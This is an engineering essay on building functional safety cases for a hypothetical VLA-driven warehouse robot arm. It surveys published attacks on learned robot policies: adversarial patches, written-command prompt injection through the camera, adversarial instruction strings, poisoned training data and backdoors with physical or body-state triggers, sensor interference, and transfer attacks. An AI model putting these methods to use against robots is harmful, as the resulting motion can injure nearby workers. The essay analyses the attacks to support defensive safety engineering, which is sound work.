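# Functional safety cases for learned robot controllers under deliberate attack

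## How a functional safety case for a robot is built

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly. It includes a laser scanner that stops a robot when somebody walks up to it, because a dead scanner or a bug in its software would leave the robot moving. It doesn't include a steel fence around the robot, which keeps people out whether or not any electronics work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written such cases on the assumption that things go wrong because parts wear out, designers make mistakes, and operators misuse equipment in ways a careful designer could have foreseen.

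That account leaves out anyone who deliberately tries to make the machine fail. Robots are now connected to plant networks where an attacker could reach them, and some run on learned policies, which are controllers trained on data to turn sensor input into motion. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, explains that a new European Union Machinery Regulation, with rules on both artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, takes effect on 20 January 2027. It is hard to judge whether a functional safety case can cover a deliberate attacker without knowing how engineers build such a case when nobody is attacking.

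### A picking cell

In a hypothetical warehouse cell, a robot arm picks metal parts out of bins and lays them on a conveyor. Workers enter to swap bins and clear jams, with no fence between them and the arm. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, this is a collaborative application. ISO now uses "collaborative" only for applications and has dropped the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with a foam block in its gripper may be dangerous with a sharp casting.

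A vision-language-action (VLA) model steers the arm. This learned policy runs on a computer beside the arm and takes in camera images and a text instruction such as "pick the two small flanges". Several times a second, it outputs a motion target, which is the place the gripper should go next. A motion controller with conventional hand-written code turns each target into joint movements.

A separate safety controller, which takes no part in the picking, receives signals from a laser scanner that sweeps the floor around the arm. It limits the arm to 800 millimetres per second when nobody is near and to 250 when the scanner detects somebody in an outer zone, and it stops the arm when somebody enters an inner zone.

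| Part | What comes in | How people change it |
|---|---|---|
| VLA model | Images from a camera over the bins and one on the wrist; joint positions; text from the warehouse order system or a worker's tablet | The supplier sends new weights every few weeks, through a cloud server and then a plant server |
| Motion controller | Motion targets from the VLA model's computer | A technician loads firmware from the robot maker, sometimes over a remote-maintenance link |
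| Safety controller | Scanner signals over a safety-rated connection | The integrator sets zones and speed limits from an engineering laptop, with a password |
| Laser scanner | Reflected light | The same laptop |

The VLA model's computer receives orders and sends pictures and logs over the plant network. It also shares a small cell network with the motion controller. The safety controller is on the cell network too, so that a screen can show why the arm has stopped, but its stop signal travels to the motor drives on separate wires.

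### From a hazard to a required grade

The builder of such a cell starts from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. They first define the machine's limits, which cover its intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space the arm can reach and the people who will be near it. They then list the hazards, usually in a workshop with people who know the job. For the picking cell, these would include the arm striking a worker and the gripper trapping a hand against the rim of a bin. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on VLA models and their failures, describes causes of such hazards that are specific to these models. A misread instruction, a hallucinated object or an unexpected motion plan could each send the arm into a worker's space.

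For each hazard, the builder estimates the risk from the severity of the injury and its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the builder follows the order of remedies in ISO 12100, which puts designing the hazard away first, protective devices second, and warnings and training last.

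A protective device that relies on control electronics performs a safety function, meaning one whose failure raises the risk of injury. In the picking cell, the main safety function is slowing and then stopping the arm when a person approaches. It includes the scanner, the safety controller and the parts that cut power to the motors. The red emergency-stop button only complements it, because somebody has to notice the danger and press the button. The builder describes the function in a safety requirements specification, which *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, ranks as the most important document. A mistake in the specification carries over into every later step. The specification records what triggers the function, what the arm must then do and how fast, in which operating modes the function applies, and what happens if the power fails.

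Even a perfectly reliable scanner does not protect people if its safety distance is set too short. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second. If the scanner, controller and brakes together need half a second to halt the arm, the inner zone has to reach at least 0.8 metres beyond the point of danger, plus any allowance for the arm's own travel. ISO 13855 covers how to calculate this distance.

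The specification must also state how dependable the function has to be, and the builder may use the scale from either of two standards. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3 for machinery. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, also has SIL 4.

Under ISO 13849 the builder rates three things, each on a two-value scale: the severity of the injury, the frequency of exposure and the possibility of escape. In the picking cell the injury could be irreversible, so the builder rates it as serious. ZVEI counts exposure as frequent if it happens more than once in fifteen minutes or takes up more than a twentieth of the operating time. Workers step up to these bins about every ten minutes, so their exposure is frequent. The possibility of escape depends on five factors, including speed. An arm moving at 800 millimetres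 per second leaves a limited chance of escape, and the builder may still rate escape as possible if the other factors are favourable. Serious injury, frequent exposure and possible escape together lead to PL d. If the arm moves faster than 1,000 millimetres per second, the speed alone means the builder must rate escape as scarcely possible, which leads to PL e.

IEC 62061 uses points to set the required safety integrity level (SIL). A broken limb or a lost finger scores 3 for severity. Exposure at least once an hour scores 5, a dangerous event that the builder judges "possible" scores 3, and harm that people could only rarely avoid scores 3. The last three scores add up to 11, which at that severity requires SIL 2, the counterpart of PL d. If the builder had judged that a dangerous event would happen only "rarely", the sum would be 10 and the requirement only SIL 1. The required level therefore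 depends partly on the builder's estimate of how often things go wrong by themselves.

For most industrial arms, a fixed requirement overrides the calculation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and reports that the new edition requires PL d or SIL 2 for Class II robots and PL b or SIL 1 for low-force Class I robots. The picking arm is in Class II.

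### What the grades mean in numbers

Each grade corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The last column of the table gives the equivalent average time between dangerous failures for one machine that runs continuously.

| PL | SIL | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
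| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure here means the loss of the safety function, which injures someone only if the arm also moves towards a person during that loss. A thousand cells running round the clock at the least reliable end of PL d would together lose the function about nine times a year, and most of those losses would harm no one.

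The number is calculated from data on the individual parts. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw, where opening a door trips a switch, which opens a contactor and cuts the motor. Manufacturers state how many cycles it takes before a tenth of their parts have failed dangerously. The figure is 20 million for this switch and 2 million for the contactor. Opening the door once a minute for sixteen hours a day makes 350,400 cycles a year. The average time to a dangerous failure is then 571 years for the switch, 57 for the contactor and 52 for the two in series.

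ISO 13849 also takes structure into account, with five categories of architecture that range from a single channel with no self-testing to two channels that monitor each other and tolerate a fault. It grades diagnostic coverage too, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself. In the saw example, coverage is 73.6 per cent. Lundteigen calls this medium and accepts a single tested channel for PL d, but the bands in the same chapter class 60 to 90 per cent as "low". With low coverage, a single tested channel reaches only PL c, while two channels of the same parts would reach PL d. The picking cell therefore has two outputs from the scanner, two processors in the safety controller and two ways of cutting power to the drives.

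The function's PFH is the sum of the frequencies of its three stages. If the scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the power cut-off 2 × 10⁻⁷, the PFH is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which falls within PL d. The builder then has to verify that the achieved level is at least the required one. The checks listed in IFA (2017), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, cover the category, the failure times, the diagnostic coverage and the measures against common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables both channels. They also cover the software and the measures against systematic failures, neither of which is included in the sum.

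### Random failures and systematic failures

IEC 61508 sorts every failure of a safety system into one of two kinds. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a mailing-list post by a specialist in software dependability, quotes the definitions. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Engineers can't predict when a particular contactor will weld shut, but a large population of contactors fails at a fairly steady rate, so they can predict how often it will happen.

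A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a gap in the specification, a wiring mistake or a bug. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents removes it. If a safety controller with buggy software is replaced with a new one of the same model, the new one will fail in the same way when the same conditions recur. According to the notes in IEC 61508, such failures cannot be given an accurate statistical rate, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

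Random hardware failures are therefore quantified by the PFH, while systematic failures are addressed through required development methods, which grow stricter as the grade rises. For software, IEC 62061 has rules on development steps, requirements, programming tools, modular design, testing, documentation and change control. Both the PFH and the development methods must be satisfactory, and ZVEI notes that the PFH is necessary but not sufficient for a performance level.

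A label such as PL d is thus partly a calculation about worn parts and partly a record of how people worked. The claim about the safety controller's software is that people who write it under those rules rarely leave a dangerous error in it; nobody has run it for ten million hours to see whether it fails. Aviation makes the same distinction. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft developers set a quantitative target for hardware and a level of process rigour for software, and that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that measuring software by random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design flaws that cause its failures.

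### Why a neural network fits neither kind well

A trained network's weights do not wear out, although the computer it runs on does and can have an ordinary failure rate. Pai makes the point formally by treating a network that has stopped learning as a fixed function. The same input always produces the same output, so the network is systematically right or systematically wrong about each input. This also holds for policies that use random numbers to generate motion, if those numbers are counted as part of the input. A wrong motion target from the VLA model is therefore a systematic failure by definition.

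The remedy for systematic failures does not carry over to learned controllers. It presumes that people write a requirement, derive a design from it, turn the design into code and can trace an error back through these steps. Nobody can write a complete requirement for "a sensible next position of the gripper, given this picture", and when the model outputs a wrong position, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier can only train the model again, which may also change its output for every other picture. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such models can do after training and do not specify it beforehand. There is also no agreed list of stricter and milder methods yet. For road vehicles, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO 8800 covers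 artificial intelligence but does not vary its methods with the integrity level.

So some researchers try the other treatment and give the network a number. The case for doing so is not silly. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reasons that an image classifier inside a safety-critical system will have a maximum failure rate like any other component. Pai defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

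P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the network gives an incorrect output for input x and 0 if the output is correct, and P(x) is how often x occurs in use. Pai applies the idea to an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the sign-detecting component 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai uses that limit to derive how many of twelve successive images must contain a detection and how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

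The randomness in this sum comes entirely from P(x), which describes the world and not the network. A contactor has the same failure rate wherever it is installed, within its rated conditions. The network's failure probability holds only for one distribution of inputs, and only if nobody is choosing those inputs. Moving the camera, changing the packaging or installing new lamps can make that probability obsolete even if the network's weights stay the same.

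### The case on paper

Both treatments are hard to apply to the VLA model, so the builder of the picking cell prudently gives it no credit. The safety case then doesn't need to claim that the model behaves well. Lee and colleagues describe the usual form of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

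For the cell, the top claim is that the arm does not expose workers to unacceptable risk while it picks parts in this warehouse, with this layout and these people. The argument is that the hazard list is complete, that the arm will slow and stop before it reaches an approaching person whatever motion target the VLA model produces, and that the safety function achieves PL d, the level required for this risk. The evidence consists of the workshop records, the PFH calculation, the software development records, and measurements of the arm's stopping time and distance after a stop signal.

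The words "whatever motion target" are true only if nothing the VLA model does can disturb the scanner, the safety controller or the wires to the drives. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including British regulators. The evidence that participants wanted included tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. One of the workshop's case studies, a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material, has a conventional control system and a separate safety agent, which its developers verify with formal methods.

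The arrangement also accommodates some updates. Classical safety cases assume that the assured configuration doesn't change, and Lee and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when an outside supplier can change a model without notice. The picking cell receives new weights every few weeks, but its safety case remains valid because it contains no claim about the weights. The case would no longer hold if the scanner's zones changed, or if there were a hazard the scanner cannot catch, such as a worker who is already leaning over the bin when the arm starts to move.

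### Someone who wants the arm to hit a person

The safety calculation relies on faults occurring independently of circumstances. The chance that a contactor welds shut does not depend on whether someone is within reach of the arm, whether the other channel is healthy or when the last inspection took place. Two unlikely events therefore have to coincide before anybody is hurt, but an attacker can make them coincide. The attacker can wait until a worker bends over the bins, attack the laptop that sets the zones instead of the two well-built channels, and try inputs on a copy of the VLA model until one works.

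IEC 61508 notes that "a systematic failure can be induced by simulating the failure cause." Engineers do this to reproduce bugs, but an attacker can do it to injure someone, and can repeat it on every robot cell that runs the same software.

No system can withstand an attacker who can do anything, so security engineers write a threat model, a statement of what a particular attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. For the picking cell, one threat model might describe a visitor who wants to halt the warehouse, knows only that the arm uses cameras, and can do no more than leave a printed card in a bin. Another might describe an intruder on the supplier's update server who knows the VLA model completely and can replace its weights, but cannot reach the safety controller. A third might describe a dismissed technician who still has the password to the engineering laptop and wants to hurt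 someone. The safety case above covers the intruder reasonably well, at least on paper, but it does not cover the technician, who can shrink the inner zone to nothing while every component still meets its PFH.

The hazard list, risk estimate, required grade, architecture, evidence and argument were all developed with faults in mind. The builder therefore has to check whether the reasoning behind each one still holds when an attacker, within a stated threat model, chooses the input, time and place, and work out what to add where it does not.

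## What attackers can do to a learned policy

An attacker can often change what a robot does by altering what its learned policy takes in, without breaking into the policy, because the policy turns an altered input into motion just as it does a normal one. In the picking cell, a visitor can leave a printed card in a bin, somebody with a login to the warehouse order system can change the text instruction, and somebody near the camera or its cable can alter the image. A supplier of training recordings can plant a behaviour months before the arm first moves.

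Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can calculate how each image pixel affects each output. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and observe the resulting motions, or may only have a model similar to the target.

Most of the experiments use the same few models and the same simulator. LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects around a table, with ten tasks in each of four suites. OpenVLA is a VLA model with seven billion parameters and public weights, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version with a better training recipe. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a different architecture and training data. Even without an attack, OpenVLA completes about 76 per cent of LIBERO tasks, π0 a little over 90 per cent, and OpenVLA-OFT about 97 per cent.

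### Failure, chosen motion and dangerous motion

Many papers report an "attack success rate", but they don't all define it the same way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of attempts in which the robot fails its task, so OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 23.5 per cent with no attack and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary, harmless picture in the scene.

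Task failure includes dropping a flange, stalling and swinging at a worker, so a safety case needs two narrower outcomes. The first is a specific motion that the attacker wanted. The second is motion that could injure someone, because the arm moves too fast, comes too close to a person or carries something sharp towards them. Either can occur without the other, since an attacker may only make the arm move a box harmlessly, and an arm moving at random may hit someone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ANNIE* that a robot can break a safety limit and still finish its task, so a failure rate can miss the dangerous cases altogether.

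### Changing the scene

An adversarial patch is an image computed to push a model towards wrong outputs. The attacker pastes a patch into many recorded images, checks how the model's output changes, adjusts the patch and repeats. The attacker also varies the patch's position and angle so that a single patch works in many places, and can then print it.

Early patches looked like coloured noise. Han and colleagues used an image-generating model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures but still steer the robot towards a motion the attacker chooses, such as standing still. Their patches made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO attempt when the researchers had white-box access to the model, and 86 per cent of attempts when they had black-box access and could see only the model's motions. The black-box version needed about 205,000 queries for each patch. If the picking cell's model handles five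 images a second, those queries would occupy it for more than eleven hours, which the warehouse would surely notice. An attacker with a private copy of the model could run them unobserved.

A small patch can be enough. With white-box access, a patch covering 2 per cent of the image caused failure in 77 per cent of attempts, and one covering 5 per cent did so in 99 per cent. If the camera above the bins covers an area of 1.2 by 0.9 metres, 5 per cent of that area is slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper.

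Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They showed this on one task and gave no success rate. The result still matters for the picking cell, where a worker who goes in to clear a jam and finds the arm standing still may lean in and remove the patch from the bin. That could set the arm moving again, so the scanner has to keep it stopped while the worker is reaching in.

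One possible reason patches work so well is that they disturb a model's estimate of where the robot is. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, noticed that an older type of patch came to resemble the robot's gripper. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that the patch produced strong robot-like features inside the model at the patch's location.

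Some of the damage comes from having any unfamiliar object in view. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the harmless picture required no skill to make and raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points, about a fifth of the rise caused by their white-box patch. Lu, Yu and colleagues found a much smaller effect from random noise, which lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5 to 71.7 per cent, so this share of the damage depends on the test.

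Attackers may also have less information than these experiments assume. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker record only the start of the robot's movement, then kept the patch fixed for the rest. The patch still lowered task success in simulation and on a real robot. The method uses the model's internal attention maps to place the patch, so a passing visitor could not carry out the attack alone.

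### Changing the instruction

In the picking cell, text reaches the VLA model from the order system or a worker's tablet. An attacker with access to either can type a different valid instruction, and the arm will pick the wrong part. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that use AI, also point out that an instruction with no harmful language can lead to a hazardous action in the wrong surroundings. "Put the casting to the left of the tray" is dangerous if somebody's hand is there, and a filter that checks only the words can't detect the hand.

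Other attacks use text that no operator would write. OpenVLA represents motions as tokens, just as a language model represents pieces of words. A method for finding odd strings of characters that make a chatbot give a forbidden answer can therefore search for strings that make a robot produce a particular motion. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, by Jones, Robey and colleagues, takes this approach. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks on VLA models, describes the attack as causing specific wrong behaviours rather than general failure.

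RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two attacks from 2024, target robots in which a large language model writes the plan and other software carries it out. The attacker must persuade the language model not to refuse. In contrast, a model like OpenVLA has no separate step at which it could refuse. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tries to address this by training robot models on real camera footage to reject malicious instructions and avoid harming people.

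Attackers can also give a robot instructions through its camera. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes placing written commands in the surroundings, which a vision-language model then reads and follows. The attacker never needs to query the target system. On a small ground vehicle with a camera, the attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time despite changes in distance, lighting and text angle. The vehicle was a real machine, but it was steered by a vision-language model and was not a VLA-controlled arm, so the picking cell's builder should treat a handwritten note in a bin as a plausible attack with an unknown success rate.

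### Poisoning the training data or the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, planted one using only training data. Their attacker knows nothing about the model and does not control its training, but can add demonstrations to a dataset that someone else will use. One in ten demonstrations had a box with a toxic-material label on the table, and in these the arm ignored its instruction, picked up the box and put it on the right-hand side.

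They then tested the trained models in LIBERO, with and without the box. Unlike most papers, theirs counts task failures separately from cases where the attacker's goal was achieved. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent.

| Model | Success with clean training, no box | Success with poisoned training, no box | Task failure with box | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
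| π0 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 79.6 | 98.9 | 58.4 |

A test without the box would not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models did at least as well as the clean ones. The last two columns show why failing the task and doing what the attacker wanted need separate counts. OpenVLA failed almost every time the box was there, but did what the attacker wanted in only 58 per cent of attempts. In most of the other attempts, the gripper touched the box and then failed to grasp it or to put it in the right place. The better model did what the attacker wanted more often. The researchers found that the trigger's size hardly mattered, but its colour did.

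*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter the model itself, such as a company that trains models for others. The backdoor reached nearly 100 per cent attack success with little loss on clean tasks, and it survived further training on new data. Its survival is a problem for the picking cell's supplier, who might download a public model, train it on pictures of flanges and assume that this removes any backdoor. The effect of the attack was disruption, though, and Zhou, Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting motions as random.

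Looking for suspicious objects in the bins wouldn't catch every trigger. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a state of the robot's body, so nothing unusual appears in the camera image. The paper suggests that such a robot might move unpredictably towards people. *AttackVLA* adds a backdoor that starts a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, and reports high success rates on three types of VLA model in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

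### Altering the sensor signal

Some attacks corrupt a sensor's output rather than changing the scene, as a patch does. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects six known attacks on cameras and two on microphones. The paper assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model and never touches the robot's software. A laser can saturate the camera's chip. Electromagnetic interference on the camera's data connection can make the receiver lose lines of the image, so that colours change or two frames run together. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, whose software then corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The attacker can switch all of these attacks on and off at will.

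The researchers simulated these effects at three strengths on four VLA models, then tried the attacks on a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. They found that the drop in task success varied with the model, the task and the type of attack. They attacked the microphone with a spoken command to ignore the instruction and stay still. The picking cell has no microphone, but it has ordinary cameras over its bins and on the arm's wrist.

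An attacker with access to the image data can make much subtler changes. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, which is very hard for a person to see, to make the model output its "stop" signal whatever the user asked for. The attack was white-box and used images from LIBERO. It succeeded in 95 per cent of cases on OpenVLA, 73 per cent on SpatialVLA and 60 per cent on π0. A stopped arm is normally the safe state in the picking cell, but if the gripper has just trapped a hand against the rim of a bin, stopping the arm keeps the hand trapped.

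Attackers can also interfere with the model's output. In the picking cell, motion targets cross a small network to reach the motion controller. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested VLA models against 17 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, surroundings and actions. The models were most vulnerable to disturbed actions, and existing models hardened against visual disturbance gained no robustness to the other kinds.

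### Motion that could hurt somebody

Of these attack studies, only *ANNIE* measures motion against limits meant to protect people. Huang and colleagues took their criteria from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with humans, and sorted violations into three classes. In a "critical" violation, a gripper holding a dangerous tool comes within a set distance of a person. In a "dangerous" one, the arm or the object it holds moves too fast, or the gripper lets go too early. A "risky" one is a collision with an object when nobody is near, so it threatens equipment more than people.

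One paper describes attacks on two fairly small learned policies, ACT and BAKU, in nine simulated scenarios such as cutting an apple. The attacker had white-box access and could alter the images on their way to the model. A separate network chose the direction in which the arm should drift for each frame, and the attack then changed the image until the policy moved that way. Averaged over both policies, the results table gives violations in 72 per cent of critical tests, 52 per cent of dangerous ones and 50 per cent of risky ones, but the paper's introduction gives 52, 67 and 50 per cent. The table doesn't include violations without an attack, so it is hard to say how much of this the attacker caused. Each figure also rests on only 20 test runs per scenario.

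Under attack, the BAKU policy broke a limit in 66 per cent of tests, often with an obvious change of path. The ACT policy broke one in 50 per cent, and its path in the researchers' plots stayed close to the original. A monitor that looks for sudden jerks would probably catch some of the attacks on BAKU but few of those on ACT.

They then tested the attack on a real robot, a UR3 arm with a knife in its gripper, by applying it to recorded image sequences and replaying the resulting motions on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the knife turned towards and approached a person standing nearby. This is the strongest evidence that an attack on a learned policy can produce motion that could injure someone, although the robot was not responding to live images.

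The equipment list includes the arm, a mobile base, a gripper and two cameras, but no laser scanner or separate safety controller. The experiment therefore measures what the policy would do without an independent safeguard to stop the robot. In the picking cell, the scanner should stop the arm once somebody enters the inner zone, whatever the model outputs, but none of the attack studies tested that claim. The 4-in-10 figure does not estimate the risk in the picking cell, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model to behave safely if the scanner fails.

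### Transfer to other models and to real robots

A white-box attack on the picking cell needs the supplier's weights. An attacker may be able to do without them by building the patch on a public model and hoping that it works on the private one. Lu, Yu and colleagues tested this by optimising patches on OpenVLA and using them against other models they had no information about. The patch covered about 5 per cent of the image. The table shows task success in LIBERO, in per cent.

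| Model under attack | Clean | Patch from a simulation-trained OpenVLA | Patch from an OpenVLA trained on real-robot footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA itself (white-box) | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The patch nearly disabled a model closely related to the one it came from. It had much less effect on more distantly related models, and on π0 the loss was only six to nine points. Han and colleagues later tried the same method against a variant called π0-FAST, with a similar result. The robot failed 26 per cent of attempts with that patch, against about 21 per cent with a harmless picture in the same place.

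Lu, Yu and colleagues explain transfer by a similarity between the models' internal representations. Suppose a patch shifts the image features inside the attacker's model by Δz, and shifts those inside the target by Δg. If the target's features are roughly a linear function of the attacker's, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the linear function stretches any direction, and ε is an upper bound on its error. With a large σ and a small ε, a strong effect on the attacker's model guarantees an effect on the target. As the models grow less alike, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Even when it guarantees a shift in the target's features, it doesn't predict which way the arm will move.

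For the picking cell, the origin of the VLA model matters as much as the secrecy of its weights. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks* assumes an attacker who optimises a patch on a public model and uses it against fine-tuned versions whose tasks the attacker does not know. A supplier who starts from OpenVLA and keeps the final weights secret leaves that attacker with most of what they need. A supplier with a private base model is better protected against transferred patches, but is still exposed to anyone who can query the model at length.

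Transfer looks even weaker when the attacker wants a particular dangerous motion. Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 10 per cent of tests when they built it on a substitute for ACT, against 50 per cent when they had full access to ACT. Pushing the arm in random directions succeeded just as often as the transferred attack. Their attack also did poorly in scenarios it had not been trained on.

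There is less evidence from real robots than the word "physical" in these papers suggests. The patches in the last column of the table above come from a model trained on real footage, but the robot they attack is simulated. *VLAGuard* (2026), a study of patch attacks and a defence against them, has the largest set of real trials, about 2,000. Under severe patch attacks, average task success was 23 per cent without the defence and 67 per cent with it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks on robot control by test platform, and simulators such as MuJoCo make up much of that list.

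The builder can reasonably conclude that an attacker with a copy of the model, or of a closely related one, can make a VLA-driven arm fail almost at will. It is well established in simulation that backdoors can make the arm perform motions the attacker chooses. Only one study, which assumed white-box access, has shown an attack causing dangerous motion, but few researchers have tried, so a safety case can't treat the lack of evidence as reassuring.

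### The assumptions that attacks defeat

The picking cell's safety case does not rely on the VLA model, so none of these results contradicts it directly. But if the warehouse wanted to shrink the scanner's outer zone because the model has learned to slow down near people, the case would need test results for the model. Those results would support a smaller zone only under three assumptions. The test data must represent the conditions of use. The inputs must be correct, meaning that the camera image shows the actual scene and the text is what the operator asked for. The model on the robot must be the one the supplier validated.

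A backdoor violates the last assumption only when somebody replaces the weights after validation. If the poison was already in the training data, the supplier validated the same model that runs on the robot, but missed the backdoor because no test contained the trigger. Pai's sum for the probability of failure gives the same result with or without the backdoor, because the backdoor adds errors only on inputs that have zero probability in the test data.

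| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Assumption it defeats | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or written command in the scene | A spot in the camera's view | Representative test data | The camera shows the scene correctly, but no test scene contained such an object |
| Changed text instruction | The order system or a tablet | Correct inputs | The text is not what the operator asked for |
| Poisoned training data | Recordings that the supplier trains on | Representative test data | The supplier validated this model, but never with the trigger present |
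| Replaced weights | The update server or the model's computer | Model as validated | The test results describe a different model |
| Altered sensor signal | The camera's surroundings, its cable or the image data | Correct inputs | The image no longer shows what is in front of the camera |

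## Finding the hazards an attacker can cause with STPA-Sec

A safety case covers only the hazards on its list, and the builder of the picking cell wrote that list with faults in mind. The attacks on learned policies are a reason to review it, because a printed card, a valid instruction or a file of poisoned weights can make the arm move dangerously while the cameras, computers and motors all work as designed. Two widely used tools for tracing accidents to their causes don't help much here, because engineers who use them start from parts that fail.

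### Where fault trees and failure tables stop

To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as the arm moving while somebody stands too close, and works down through AND and OR branches to the component failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer instead starts with the components and lists each way each one can fail and what would follow. For the picking cell, both would include a dead scanner, a stuck output on the safety controller and a welded contactor.

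Neither would lead the engineer to the dismissed technician who still has the laptop password. Suppose the technician cuts the inner zone from 0.8 metres to 0.4. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses 0.4 metres in a quarter of a second, but the arm needs half a second to halt, so it is still moving for a quarter of a second after the person reaches it. An inspector who examined every part afterwards would find nothing broken, because the scanner detected the person where its settings required, the safety controller sent its stop signal at once, and the contactors opened.

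Accidents like this happen without attackers too. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines, but they also produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which the software requirements didn't mention. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had failed, and anyone able to imitate the leg signal could have caused the same crash on purpose. Leveson (2020) concludes more generally that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability.

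An engineer can add a box labelled "someone changes the zone settings" to a fault tree, but only after thinking of that attack, so the tree doesn't help find it. The box's probability is also hard to estimate because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, people, like software, don't fail at random.

### From losses to unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as control problems, in which a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give a necessary one. Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate attacks in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, calling the new method STPA-Sec. They wanted analysts to focus less on threats and more on how a system's structure lets it enter a vulnerable state.

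The analyst carries out the same steps as in ordinary STPA and considers deliberate causes only at the end. The argument for this order is that designers control the system but know little about who might attack it. A lock on the zone settings, for example, stops the technician, a thief with the laptop and an honest colleague who types the wrong number.

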